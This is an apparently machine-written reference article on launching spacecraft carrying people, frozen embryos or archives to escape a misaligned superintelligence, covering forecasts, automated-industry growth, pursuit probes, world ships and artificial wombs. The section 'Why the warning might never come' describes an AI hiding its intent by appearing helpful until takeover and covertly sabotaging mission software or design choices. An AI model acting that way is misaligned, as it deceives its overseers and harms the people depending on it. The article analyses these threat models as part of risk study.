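# Launching human seed probes to escape a misaligned superintelligence

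## The idea of escaping by launch, and the conditions it must meet

A human seed probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that would carry people, frozen embryos or an archive away from Earth, so that humanity, or at least a record of it, survives an artificial intelligence that has taken control of the planet. The proposal borrows from an older argument for settling other worlds as insurance against nuclear war or an asteroid strike. Most of the difficulty comes from the possibility that an AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue the survivors.

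### The AI a seed would be fleeing

A misaligned superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, whose goals conflict with human survival or control. It could have such goals without hating anyone. The standard example is a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible, which would treat people as obstacles or raw material. Takeover is the point after which humans can no longer stop or redirect such a system. Extinction might come much later or not at all, but after takeover a launch from Earth could go ahead only if the AI allowed it.

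The usual argument that a misaligned superintelligence would leave Earth, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed, is that more energy and matter help with almost any large goal. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, so Earth has only a tiny fraction of the resources a paperclip maximiser could use.

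The AI could launch one self-replicating probe instead of building a ship for every star. Such a probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination. One probe would become more than a hundred billion after 37 doublings (a calculation made for this reference), so travel time would probably limit the spread more than manufacturing. If the expansion front, the outer edge of the region the machines have reached, moved at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c), it would take about a million years to cross the Milky Way, which is roughly 100,000 light-years wide.

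The argument depends on the AI having an open-ended goal. An AI with a small, local goal would have less use for other stars, although it might still want to stop competitors from reaching them.

Optimists and pessimists about AI both expect it to spread into space, but they disagree about whether humans will have any say in it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across the board) will let humans colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030", according to Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*. He qualified his wider forecast of abundance with "if everything goes well" (Fortune, 2025). Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, has long warned that humanity may be only the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts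 a computer's main software). By October 2026 he was describing that role as a possible success that could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

### Mars as a bolt-hole

The best-known version of the escape idea is Musk's plan for a city on Mars. In 2014, Google co-founder Larry Page summed up its purpose as "to back up humanity" (Fortune, 2023). Musk has spoken of putting a million people there by 2050, according to Nolan's *DeepMind's boss joins Bill Gates, Werner Herzog, and many others*.

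The best-known objection to escaping by launch comes from a lunch conversation between Hassabis and Musk. They met at a conference in 2012, when Hassabis was running a small London start-up called DeepMind, and he later visited the SpaceX factory near Los Angeles, where they talked in the canteen. Three published accounts of the conversation disagree about its subject.

The earliest example appeared in a 2017 Vanity Fair profile of Elon Musk. Musk told Demis Hassabis that interplanetary colonisation was the most important project in the world. Hassabis replied that the most important project was the one he was working on, superintelligence. Musk said this was one reason to colonise Mars, since people would need a refuge if AI turned on them. Hassabis, amused, said AI would simply follow them there.

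In the second account, given in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk wanted Mars as a refuge from world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and it was Hassabis who suggested adding AI to the list of threats. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. Nobody in this account mentions machines following people to Mars.

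The line appeared again three months later in the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023). In its account, Musk described Mars as an escape from overpopulation and other dangers. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow and destroy humanity on Mars too. Musk was speechless because he had not thought of "that particular danger", and he soon invested.

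The accounts conflict on whether Musk already saw Mars as a shelter from AI or first learned of the danger of AI that day. The New York Times wording is also consistent with Musk having thought about AI but not about its ability to travel. Gizmodo merged the stories into something similar, saying that fear of AI was a main reason for the Mars plan but that Hassabis's point had never occurred to Musk. Neither man immediately responded when Nolan asked for comment. The two 2023 accounts also disagree about when Musk quarrelled with Page over whether machines might replace people. Isaacson places the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013, and Metz and colleagues place it at one in 2015. Given these disagreements, it would be unwise to rely on the exact words reported from the lunch.

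The objection holds regardless of who said what. An AI that had taken over Earth's industry would have the rockets that took the colonists to Mars. It might not need them, because if the colony exchanges data with Earth, the AI can reach the colony's computers by radio. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to get there, depending on where the planets are in their orbits.

Musk seems to have concluded from the danger of AI that the work of reaching Mars should go faster. In March 2023 he talked to Isaacson about the window for building a self-sustaining Mars colony before an AI apocalypse, and said that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". In the same conversation he announced a new AI company, meant to make AI safe. Three years later, according to *Musk: "AI is inevitable"* (Advanced Television, 2026), he told The Economist that superintelligent AI was inevitable, that Mars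 had only ever been a way to carry human consciousness into the far future, and that AI would be part of any such plan. A plan that takes AI along is an escape from AI only if people can trust the AI on board.

### The "plan B" list

Less famous people have suggested going farther than Mars. In an online discussion of "plan B", or what to try if researchers cannot make superintelligent AI safe in time, one participant listed four options and another responded to each. The exchange is short and informal, but it contains most of the later arguments.

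The first option was to settle Mars, the Moon or the asteroids in case the destruction stopped at Earth. Its proposer thought this unlikely and added that, in an ideal world, safety research would get orders of magnitude more money than space colonies. A more critical reply argued that an ordinary goal gives an AI no reason to treat Earth differently, so it would spare Mars only if somebody had written an exception for Earth's surroundings into its code. Anyone able to write that exception could as easily write one that spared a single room on Earth, so the rocket would be unnecessary.

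This seems right about superintelligence but too strong about AI in general. A weaker system might kill most people, for example with an engineered virus, while still depending on power stations that people run. The AI could then fail when the power stations did, and a colony on Mars would have a good chance of surviving. This is an argument for a colony, but it applies only to AIs that never become very capable.

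The second option was to copy human minds into digital form and transmit them into space, in the hope that someone would receive them. No AI could catch up with the signal, since nothing travels faster than light. (A more extreme variant would aim data at the cosmic event horizon, the distance beyond which nothing leaving here now can ever arrive.) The critic replied that there are probably no aliens nearby to receive the signal, that a mind is a great deal of data to send so far, and that the AI could travel to wherever the signal went. If the receiver were 100 light-years away and the AI's machine left with the signal at 0.9c, the copied minds would have about 11 years before it arrived. At 0.99c they would have about one. (These figures were calculated for this reference.) The critic added that the receivers might be cruel, which would make transmission worse than death for the people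 transmitted.

The third idea was to radio aliens for help. Hostile aliens might hear the message, but a species that is certain to die has little to lose, and a friendly civilisation might know how to control AI. The critic doubted that calling would change anything, because aliens advanced enough to help could already know about humanity and have some reason for keeping away. The proposer's argument also requires doom to be nearly certain, because if there is a fair chance that the AI turns out harmless, broadcasting to unknown listeners puts that chance at risk.

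The last option, suggested not entirely seriously, was to stay behind and be useful to the AI. The critic answered that an AI with advanced manufacturing could turn a person's atoms into a better servant that didn't need food or sleep.

### Outrunning, hiding and leaving a record

These proposals run together three aims that call for different spacecraft.

A seed meant to outrun the AI must leave early and fly fast enough to stay ahead of anything sent after it. It does not much matter who sees it leave. But living people need to stop somewhere, and once they do, a lead that was safe in flight begins to shrink.

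Hiding requires nearly the opposite. Anything that uses energy gives off waste heat as infrared radiation, and a powerful engine is visible from far away, so to stay unnoticed a seed should be small, cold and probably slow. It also cannot send messages home or to anyone else.

An archive meant as a record has the easiest journey, since nobody has to survive it. But it succeeds only if someone other than the AI finds it and can read it, and any marking that helps strangers notice it also helps the AI. There may also be no strangers to find it. Musk thinks it very unlikely that intelligent life exists beyond Earth and has said that this belief underlies the ventures, as Rogelberg (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. If Musk is right, the archive's only possible readers are humans who escaped some other way or a species that has yet to evolve.

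Mars serves none of these aims well because it is close, visible and in regular contact with Earth. Nothing can overtake a transmission, but it only works if someone receives it, just as the archive only works if someone finds it.

### Five conditions, all at once

Whichever aim its builders choose, a launch has to meet five conditions.

1. The launch happens in time. The seed must leave before takeover, with a useful head start. The head start, written T, is the number of years between the seed's departure and the departure of the first pursuer, a machine sent specifically to intercept it.
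2. The seed can sustain itself. A colony that needs spare parts from Earth dies with Earth, only later. Embryos need machines that can gestate and raise children with no adult present, and an archive has to stay readable.
3. Nothing catches it on the way. This holds if the pursuers are too slow or leave too late. It also holds if the AI never sends any.
4. Nothing finds it afterwards. The expansion front could reach a settled seed thousands of years later without anything having looked for it.
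5. The attempt does not make the outcome worse for everyone else. A launch could take money from safety research, or give the AI a reason to strike early. The escapers might build a rival AI, a second superintelligence with different goals, and the first AI could foresee that. There is a quieter cost as well: if the people who build AI believe they have a way out, they have less reason to be careful with the planet everyone else lives on.

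The chance of meeting all five conditions is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each term after the first is the chance of meeting that condition given that the earlier ones were met. In an example with numbers invented for this reference, every term is 30% and the overall chance is about 0.24%, or roughly one in 400. If the terms are equal, each must be about 63% for a 10% overall chance and about 87% for a 50% chance.

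Such chains can mislead because the conditions are not independent. If a seed escaped because the AI had no interest in it, then the AI is probably not searching for it either, and the fourth term should be much higher than 30%. But a launch early enough to precede takeover would have to use cruder machines, which lowers the odds that the seed can look after itself.

Sending more seeds helps less than one might hope, because the whole fleet must leave in time and must not make things worse on Earth. At 30% for each condition, those two limit the chance of success to 9%, however many seeds there are. A single seed has a 2.7% chance of passing the second, third and fourth conditions. If a hundred seeds leave together and their fortunes on those three are independent, which is a generous assumption, the chance that at least one passes all three is 1 − (1 − 0.027)¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. The overall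 chance of success is then about 8.4%.

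## How much warning and head start a launch could have

People have to build and launch a seed before takeover. The head start, T, begins when the seed leaves, so it includes any years before takeover as well as the years the AI needs to build a pursuer. These two periods can differ greatly in length. An AI that seized control tomorrow would have no interstellar spacecraft, so a seed that had already left would have a head start of years. An AI that waited until robots had built a large industry in space might send a pursuer within days of taking over.

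### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Most forecasters give dates for what AI will be able to do. A takeover would come later by some uncertain margin, or never. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, separates several dates that people tend to confuse, including the arrival of a given capability, the point of no return (which matches takeover as defined earlier), and visible takeover, when AIs are plainly in charge. A seed has to leave before the point of no return, but its builders might notice nothing until the visible takeover.

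Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway AI progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. This is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. They changed their minds because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. That put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the group had judged that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace and that its own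 forecasts had barely changed.

A forecast that moves this far in three months deserves some caution, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

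Some well-placed people expect a little more time. Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

The widest gap between forecasts is in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion that Patel hosted and published on 27 November. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of AI that outdoes any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can improve itself very far on a fixed stock of computer chips. If better AIs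 get much more out of the same chips, they can use them to build still better AIs, and ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to rely on.

Getting from capability to takeover adds an unknown delay. Kokotajlo thinks that, without a substantial slowdown, people will probably lose control within a couple of years. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks a takeover is possible within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself thinks passing the point of no return in 2027 is realistic but unlikely. Anyone planning a seed would therefore have to prepare for a deadline between one and about 15 years away, and could not rule out a later one.

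### What could be ready in time

Human spaceflight is far behind these dates. No one has travelled much farther than the Moon. SpaceX's Mars plans depend on Starship, a rocket meant to be fully reusable and to lift more than 100 tonnes into orbit. A Starship bound for Mars would first need several tanker flights to refill it in space. In February 2026 Musk said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a self-growing city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, whereas one on Mars would take more than twenty. NASA said that month that it aimed to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028, after a docking test in Earth orbit in 2027.

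An efficient crossing to Mars is also possible only about every 26 months, when the planets line up. One window fell in late 2026 and the next comes around the end of 2028, so if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, there will be no good chance to leave for Mars first. Erdil's median of 2040 leaves about six more windows, which is enough for an outpost, but even by Musk's estimate the city would come several years too late.

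An outpost also differs from a self-sufficient settlement. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since November 2000, but cargo ships still bring their food and spare parts, even though it is only about 400 kilometres up. A colony cut off from Earth would have to make its own medicines, pumps and eventually computer chips. Nobody has come close to this off Earth, and it seems unlikely anybody will before most of the dates above. A small archive on an existing rocket could be ready in a few years, although it would leave the solar system slowly.

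AI might shorten the wait for an affordable seed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a scenario in which machines run most of the economy by about 2029. From around 2030, humanity starts colonising space and a misaligned AI could move against humans. The machines that made a seed affordable would also make a takeover possible, so the best time to launch might last only months. The builders would also be relying on AI throughout.

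### How fast an automated industry could grow

To send a pursuer, the AI would need energy, a launcher and something to launch. How soon it had them would depend on how quickly machines can build more machines.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. At present, extra factories are of limited use because there are no extra workers to staff them, and Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots could do all the work, including building more robots, nearly all output could go into expansion. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) applied this method to 2017 production data and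 found that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Giving up fossil fuels would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

If output doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. Over ten years, doubling annually multiplies output by about 1,000, while doubling every two years multiplies it by only 32. Humanity now uses about 19 terawatts of power. If energy use doubled along with output, then after roughly 13 doublings, by this reference's arithmetic, industry would need as much power as all the sunlight that falls on Earth. Much of it would probably have moved into space before then, even without plans to travel to other stars.

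Growth would be slower in the early years because today's economy has few autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

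There are several arguments that even this is too fast. Some jobs may resist automation. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Companies may adopt robots slowly, which he thinks would delay the boom but not prevent it. Governments may forbid it, but then the profits would go to whichever country allows it. In an interview with the research group Forethought, he estimated roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Raw materials worry him less, because mining is only about 1% of output.

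Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, objects to this style of reasoning in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh thinks people who write such scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer to be hacked, and argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) respond to the common claim that spacecraft travelling near the speed of light will follow within a few years of automated AI research. They also want more thought about what large engineering projects would take.

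Kaveh is probably right that even a superintelligence would still need to transport goods, but Binder's estimate already assumes ordinary factories with ordinary delays and no new technology. A more serious problem here is that his figure describes industry on Earth, which has air, water, roads and two centuries of accumulated equipment, and nobody has measured the doubling time of a factory on Mercury.

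Takeover would also speed growth by removing regulators and human consumers, but an AI that killed or lost its human workers before it had enough robots would be left with many idle factories. This gives it a reason to wait to take over until industry can run without people. If it waited, the seed's builders would have longer to launch, but the AI would need less time afterwards to send something after them.

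### "Eternity in six hours"

The best-known calculation of what a machine industry could do in space is in Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They worked out how hard it would be for humans to send probes to every galaxy within reach, because they wanted to know why no aliens have arrived from other galaxies. They assume that people can eventually copy anything found in nature, including self-reproduction and intelligence, and can automate any task. They allow a few millennia for this, and their timetable begins once the technology exists.

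The first step is to take apart Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun, and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight that hits them into usable energy. A tenth of that energy goes into throwing material off the planet, which takes about nine megajoules per kilogram. Half the material is suitable for collectors. Processing it and putting the collectors in orbit takes five years. The collectors then beam energy back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

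At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the original square kilometre would yield about 3 gigawatts, as much as a few large nuclear reactors. That is enough to lift about 33 kilograms of material a second, and the material lifted in the first five years would make about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. The power, lifting rate and collector area are this reference's calculations from the published assumptions. The new collectors would power the production of many more, and in the published model Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. At one-third efficiency, the finished swarm would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, more than six trillion times what humanity uses now.

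The second step is to launch the probes. Carrying fuel to speed up is very wasteful, so Armstrong and Sandberg use fixed launchers such as lasers, particle beams or coilguns (which accelerate a projectile with magnets), and assume that half the energy reaches the probe. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, the part that builds copies of itself. They base this guess on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Their upper limit for the replicator is 500 tonnes, from a detailed 1980 design that would take 500 years to copy itself.

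Most of a probe's mass is there to stop it at the far end. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed as

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

where u is the effective exhaust speed, m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass left afterwards. A fission rocket's exhaust moves at about 4% of the speed of light. Stopping 30 grams from 0.5c then takes a probe of about 31 tonnes, and stopping it from 0.8c would take 32 million tonnes. Fusion and antimatter do better, as the following table shows. Probes without rockets would go to galaxies so distant that the expansion of the universe slows them on the way.

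| Braking rocket | Launch mass | Speed | Galaxies targeted | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy with the full swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 0.5c | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 0.8c | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 1 kg | 0.99c | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The fastest probes need 40 copies because at 0.99c a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit like a grenade, and only about one probe in 31 would survive the longest trips. The six hours in the title come from the slowest row, for fusion. With 500-tonne replicators, the same launches would take 754 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output, so the claim that launching is easy depends heavily on the replicators being very small.

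### Which assumptions set the pace

Armstrong and Sandberg say the details of the Mercury plan hardly matter as long as each generation of collectors can supply the energy to build the next. They are right about whether the swarm gets built, but the details have more effect on how long it takes, which is what matters for T.

A simplified version of their model, worked out for this reference, shows which numbers count. Let k be the area of new collectors that one unit of existing area can pay for each year (about 135 on their assumptions), and let τ be the processing delay in years. Once growth settles down, its annual rate r satisfies

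r = k × e^(−rτ)

because the collectors arriving today depend on the smaller number that existed τ years ago. With the published delay of five years, r is about 0.98 and the swarm doubles every eight or nine months. It takes 41 years to finish, against about 36 in the original, which includes five years to process the last material and also allows for lifting to get easier as the planet shrinks.

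Shortening the processing delay from five years to one cuts the total from 41 years to 11. Spending a tenth as much energy on lifting raises the total to 64, and starting with a hundred times more panels saves only about five years. Processing speed therefore matters most, and an AI with good robots might well need much less than five years. But the estimate could also be too short, because the model counts only energy and leaves out the time needed to build the first mines, refineries and launchers on Mercury. It also does not solve the problem of cooling the planet's core, a concern raised in the paper.

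Launching a single pursuer would take far less than a finished swarm. Sending one 35-tonne probe at 0.5c would take about 10²¹ joules, or more than a year and a half of humanity's present energy use. In the simplified model, the collectors could supply that much in a day after about 17 years with the five-year delay, or after less than five years with the one-year delay. A pursuer that only had to crash into the seed would not need the braking rocket. Sending one kilogram at 0.99c would take about 16 hours of humanity's present energy use, though such a small craft might have trouble finding its target.

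The launcher could be a bigger obstacle than the energy. A coilgun that accelerated a probe at a million times Earth's gravity would still have to be about 1.4 million kilometres long to reach half the speed of light, which is more than three times the distance to the Moon. Lasers and particle beams avoid the long barrel, but they have to keep a beam focused on a distant, fast-moving object. Nobody has built either at anything like this scale. (The launch energies, waiting times and coilgun length are also this reference's own calculations.)

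### Why the warning might never come

A plan to keep a seed ready and launch it at the first sign of trouble works only if there is a sign. An AI that wanted control and expected resistance would do best to look helpful until resistance was useless. Its preparations could look like ordinary success, since investors and governments would also want a well-behaved AI to produce more robots, factories, data centres and power stations. By the time anyone noticed the takeover, the AI might already control the rockets and the people who operate them.

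Kaveh argues that coordinating a worldwide operation without detection would require impossible logistics. This is a good reason to think that a clumsy AI would be caught preparing, and several failed attempts might well come before a successful one. But if the seed can launch only once, a false alarm would waste that launch, and people who have seen several small incidents pass harmlessly may be no more likely to launch at the next one. The safer policy is to launch on a fixed date, with whatever technology exists by then, rather than wait for a warning.

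AI may also be involved in the mission. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that models became so good at hacking that the US government temporarily restricted exports of one of them. An engineering team that relied on AI to write its code would show the AI its plans, including the destination, route and date. The AI could remember these and act on them years later. It might also leave a flaw in the guidance software, or give the designers sensible-sounding reasons to choose a worse engine. If the seed accepted software updates by radio, even a safe design could be altered after launch. In any of these cases the AI would not need a pursuer, so T would not matter.

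The builders could keep AI out of the project by using human engineers, offline computers and older software, and by checking parts from outside suppliers, whose designers probably use AI. This might work for a simple archive, but it looks close to impossible for embryos, which need machines capable of raising children. Secrecy is even harder, since anyone with tracking equipment can see a large launch, and an AI could read about the purchases long before. A mission without AI would also take longer to build, and the forecasts leave very little time.

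### Three values for the head start

No probability distribution for T deserves much trust, so this report uses three values of its own, which cover most of the range that the forecasts and growth estimates suggest. Each value is the sum of the time from launch to takeover, the time to build up industry on Earth, and the time to build enough power and launch equipment in space.

| Case | Launch to takeover | Industry on Earth | Power and launchers in space | T |
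|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 months | already built | 6 months | 1 year |
| Middle | 1 year | 4 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Long | 10 years | 4 years | 36 years | 50 years |

In the short case, the AI keeps quiet until robots run most of the economy and already operate in space. The seed leaves near the last possible moment, perhaps because it could not be built without AI-run industry. T could be shorter than a year, or practically zero if suitable spacecraft were standing ready for another purpose.

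In the middle case, the AI takes control early and has to expand an economy that people built for themselves. The four years are Binder's estimate for the first doubling of electricity generation, and the five years in space follow from the one-year processing delay. This assumes that new launchers work without long development and that the AI keeps enough existing industry running after it takes over.

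In the long case, the seed leaves in 2030, full automation arrives on Erdil's median date of 2040, and takeover follows soon after. The AI then builds a complete swarm at the published pace before it sends anything, although it could send a single pursuer much sooner if it had reason to. A 50-year head start thus requires slow AI progress, an AI that waits until its swarm is complete, and a seed that is ready by 2030. To be ready by then, the seed would probably have to be a small archive with nobody on board.

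## What could be sent, and how fast

A small archive is the easiest seed to have ready in time, but it saves the least. A living crew saves the most but is the heaviest option. Frozen embryos may be a compromise, since thousands would fit in a flask, but something would have to gestate and raise them at the destination.

| Payload | Mass | Upkeep on the way | What has to happen at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
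| Living crew | 300,000 tonnes or more in published designs | Constant: food, air, repairs and several generations of children | The ship stops and the passengers build a settlement |
| Frozen embryos | A few kilograms, plus probably hundreds of tonnes of machines and shielding | Steady cold, protection from radiation, working computers | Machines build a home, gestate the embryos and raise the children |
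| Archive | Grams to a few tonnes | Almost none | Someone finds it, reads it and chooses to act on it |

### Living crews

The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is about 4.4 light-years away. Nobody is close to building an engine that could take people there within a lifetime, so in most published designs only the passengers' descendants would arrive. Hein, Smith and colleagues compare several in *World ships* (2020). The lightest, the Enzmann starship, would weigh 300,000 tonnes without propellant, roughly 700 times as much as the International Space Station. It would leave with 20,000 people and arrive with 200,000, burning 3 million tonnes of propellant and cruising at 0.9% of the speed of light. Another design, made of stacked ring-shaped habitats, would carry 100,000 people and weigh 10 million tonnes, plus 50 million tonnes of propellant. The heaviest, whose habitat is mostly water,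 would carry 250,000 people and weigh 2.2 trillion tonnes.

The range is wide mainly because the designers disagreed about how much room people need. The Enzmann ship is as crowded as a dense city, while the heaviest ships have the population density of sparsely settled countryside. Radiation shielding makes up more than 90% of the ring-shaped design's mass.

Upkeep may be a bigger obstacle than size. A world ship has so many parts that its maintenance system would have to repair or replace several every second for centuries. Hein and colleagues do not expect anyone to be able to afford one before 2300, long after forecasters expect superintelligence.

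People fleeing an AI would want the smallest viable crew, but estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than 400. The anthropologist John Moore studied how small bands of hunter-gatherers find mates and concluded that 80 to 150 people could avoid inbreeding. Cameron Smith, also an anthropologist, recommended 14,000 to 44,000 and considered 10,000 the minimum. The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin simulated voyages person by person. In an early version, a crew of 150 was badly inbred after 200 years and had shrunk to about a third of its original size. In a later version, 98 people were enough for a 6,300-year voyage, provided that they followed rules on who had children, when and with whom. That model left out mutation and genetic drift (random changes in which genes survive), so Marin and his co-author called 98 a lower limit.

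Moore's figure is probably too low, because real bands always exchanged partners with their neighbours. Smith's figure is high because he expected a disaster sooner or later, and a ship has no neighbours to take in the survivors. Frozen embryos from unrelated parents would remove most of the genetic problem, and the ship wouldn't need an artificial womb if women on board were willing to carry them. Edwards (2021), in *Android Noahs and embryo Arks*, similarly suggests replacing some of the adults in underground bunkers with embryos.

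But a hundred people cannot include every kind of engineer and doctor, and longer trips require more people to maintain the necessary skills. They would also need a large ship. At the ring-shaped design's 100 tonnes per person, a ship for 98 people would have a mass of almost 10,000 tonnes before propellant (calculated for this reference).

### Keeping embryos alive

*Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time Distance Bottleneck* (Crowl, Hunt and Hein, 2012) makes the fullest case for sending embryos alone. Designers usually want an interstellar probe to arrive within the careers of the scientists who launch it, so it has to be fast, heavy and expensive. If the only purpose is for humanity to survive, the ship can travel slowly. Frozen adults could also travel slowly, in principle, but cosmic rays would damage them, which limits the length of the trip, and nobody has ever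 revived a frozen person. Crowl and colleagues think near-term solar sails, which are pushed by sunlight, could be enough to launch an embryo mission once ectogenesis (gestation outside the body) is ready.

Cold storage itself seems to work well. In 2025 a couple in Ohio had a son from an embryo frozen since 1994. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) says that chemical reactions run about 700 trillion times more slowly at −196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, than in a warm body. By that figure, 10,000 years in storage would do as much chemical damage as half a millisecond at body temperature. The temperature has to stay steady, because a rise of 10 degrees would speed up decay about a hundredfold.

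Radiation is a more serious problem because cold does not stop it. The Curiosity rover measured about half a milligray of radiation a day on its way to Mars (a gray is a unit of absorbed radiation). At that rate an embryo would absorb 5 grays, enough to kill most adults without treatment, in under 30 years. In 10,000 years it would absorb about 1,750 grays, and probably more, since the Sun's magnetic field partly protects anything inside the solar system. The comparison with adults is rough because freezing prevents some of the damage by holding broken molecules in place, but also keeps the embryo from repairing itself until it thaws. Edwards cites an experiment in which freeze-dried mouse sperm produced healthy young after nine months on the International Space Station. This is encouraging, but nine months is short, and Earth's magnetic field partly shields the station.

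Embryos are small enough to shield. A layer of water ten metres thick would block about as much radiation as Earth's atmosphere, and a ball of water with that radius weighs about 4,200 tonnes. Embryos at its centre would receive around 3 grays over 10,000 years. For a trip of a century, a five-metre layer weighing about 520 tonnes would probably be enough. These doses and shield masses are this reference's own estimates. They weaken the case for going slowly, because a slow ship needs a thick shield and a solar sail could not push thousands of tonnes to a useful speed.

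The builders could avoid the radiation problem by carrying genomes as data, with many copies to correct errors, and printing the DNA on arrival. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) suggests inserting the printed DNA into stem cells brought from Earth. But the first machine that turned digital files into DNA wasted almost all of its raw material, and nobody has made a human embryo from a file.

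### Artificial wombs in 2026

An embryo ship without adults needs complete ectogenesis, from embryo to newborn. No such system existed when Edwards reviewed the field in 2021, and none exists now. Researchers have made progress on the early and late stages of pregnancy, but no system can yet support the middle stages outside the body.

The most advanced artificial wombs are for extremely premature babies. They keep the fetus in fluid and connect its umbilical cord to a membrane that adds oxygen to the blood, so the lungs can keep growing without breathing. A Spanish team has kept sheep fetuses alive this way for up to 21 days, according to the University of Barcelona's *BCNatal’s fetaLife project for extremely preterm infants achieves 21-day survival*, and one of them, Gaia, was developing normally more than a year later. The team plans its first human study for 2028–2029 if it can raise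 the money. The study would be for babies born at 22 to 26 weeks, according to El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026). The American company Vitara Biomedical reports supporting fetal lambs for up to 28 days in TechConnect World's *Next generation incubator to help premature babies safely develop outside mother’s womb*.

Matt Kemp, who leads an Australian project, thinks artificial placentas are further off, at least 10 to 15 years from clinical use, according to Xinhua's *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies* (2026). The fetus's own heart, rather than a pump, drives blood through his version, which he hopes will give babies another three or four weeks to grow. A team in Philadelphia, whose lamb experiments made the technology famous in 2017, has stressed that its device is not meant to support a whole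 pregnancy and cannot do so, as Scientific American's *Artificial Womb Trials in Humans Could Start Soon* reported.

Scientists have grown human embryos in dishes for about 13 days. By then, an embryo in the body would have burrowed into the wall of the uterus. This step, implantation, is the least understood stage of life, according to Caltech's *Uncovering The Hidden Origins of the Placenta* (2026).

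Work on mice has gone further. In October, a team led by Ding Sheng at Tsinghua University in Beijing described artificial mouse embryos made from reprogrammed body cells, without egg or sperm. The embryos formed blood vessels and a beating heart. But none became a complete animal, and fewer kept developing at each later stage, according to 彭 (2026), *探索生命起点 我国科学家构建连续发育小鼠胚胎模型*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

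Doctors count pregnancy from the mother's last period, so a fetus at 22 weeks is about 20 weeks past fertilisation. No artificial substitute for the womb exists for roughly 18 of those 20 weeks, from the second week after fertilisation to the twentieth. During this time, the organs form and the fetus depends on a placenta attached to its mother.

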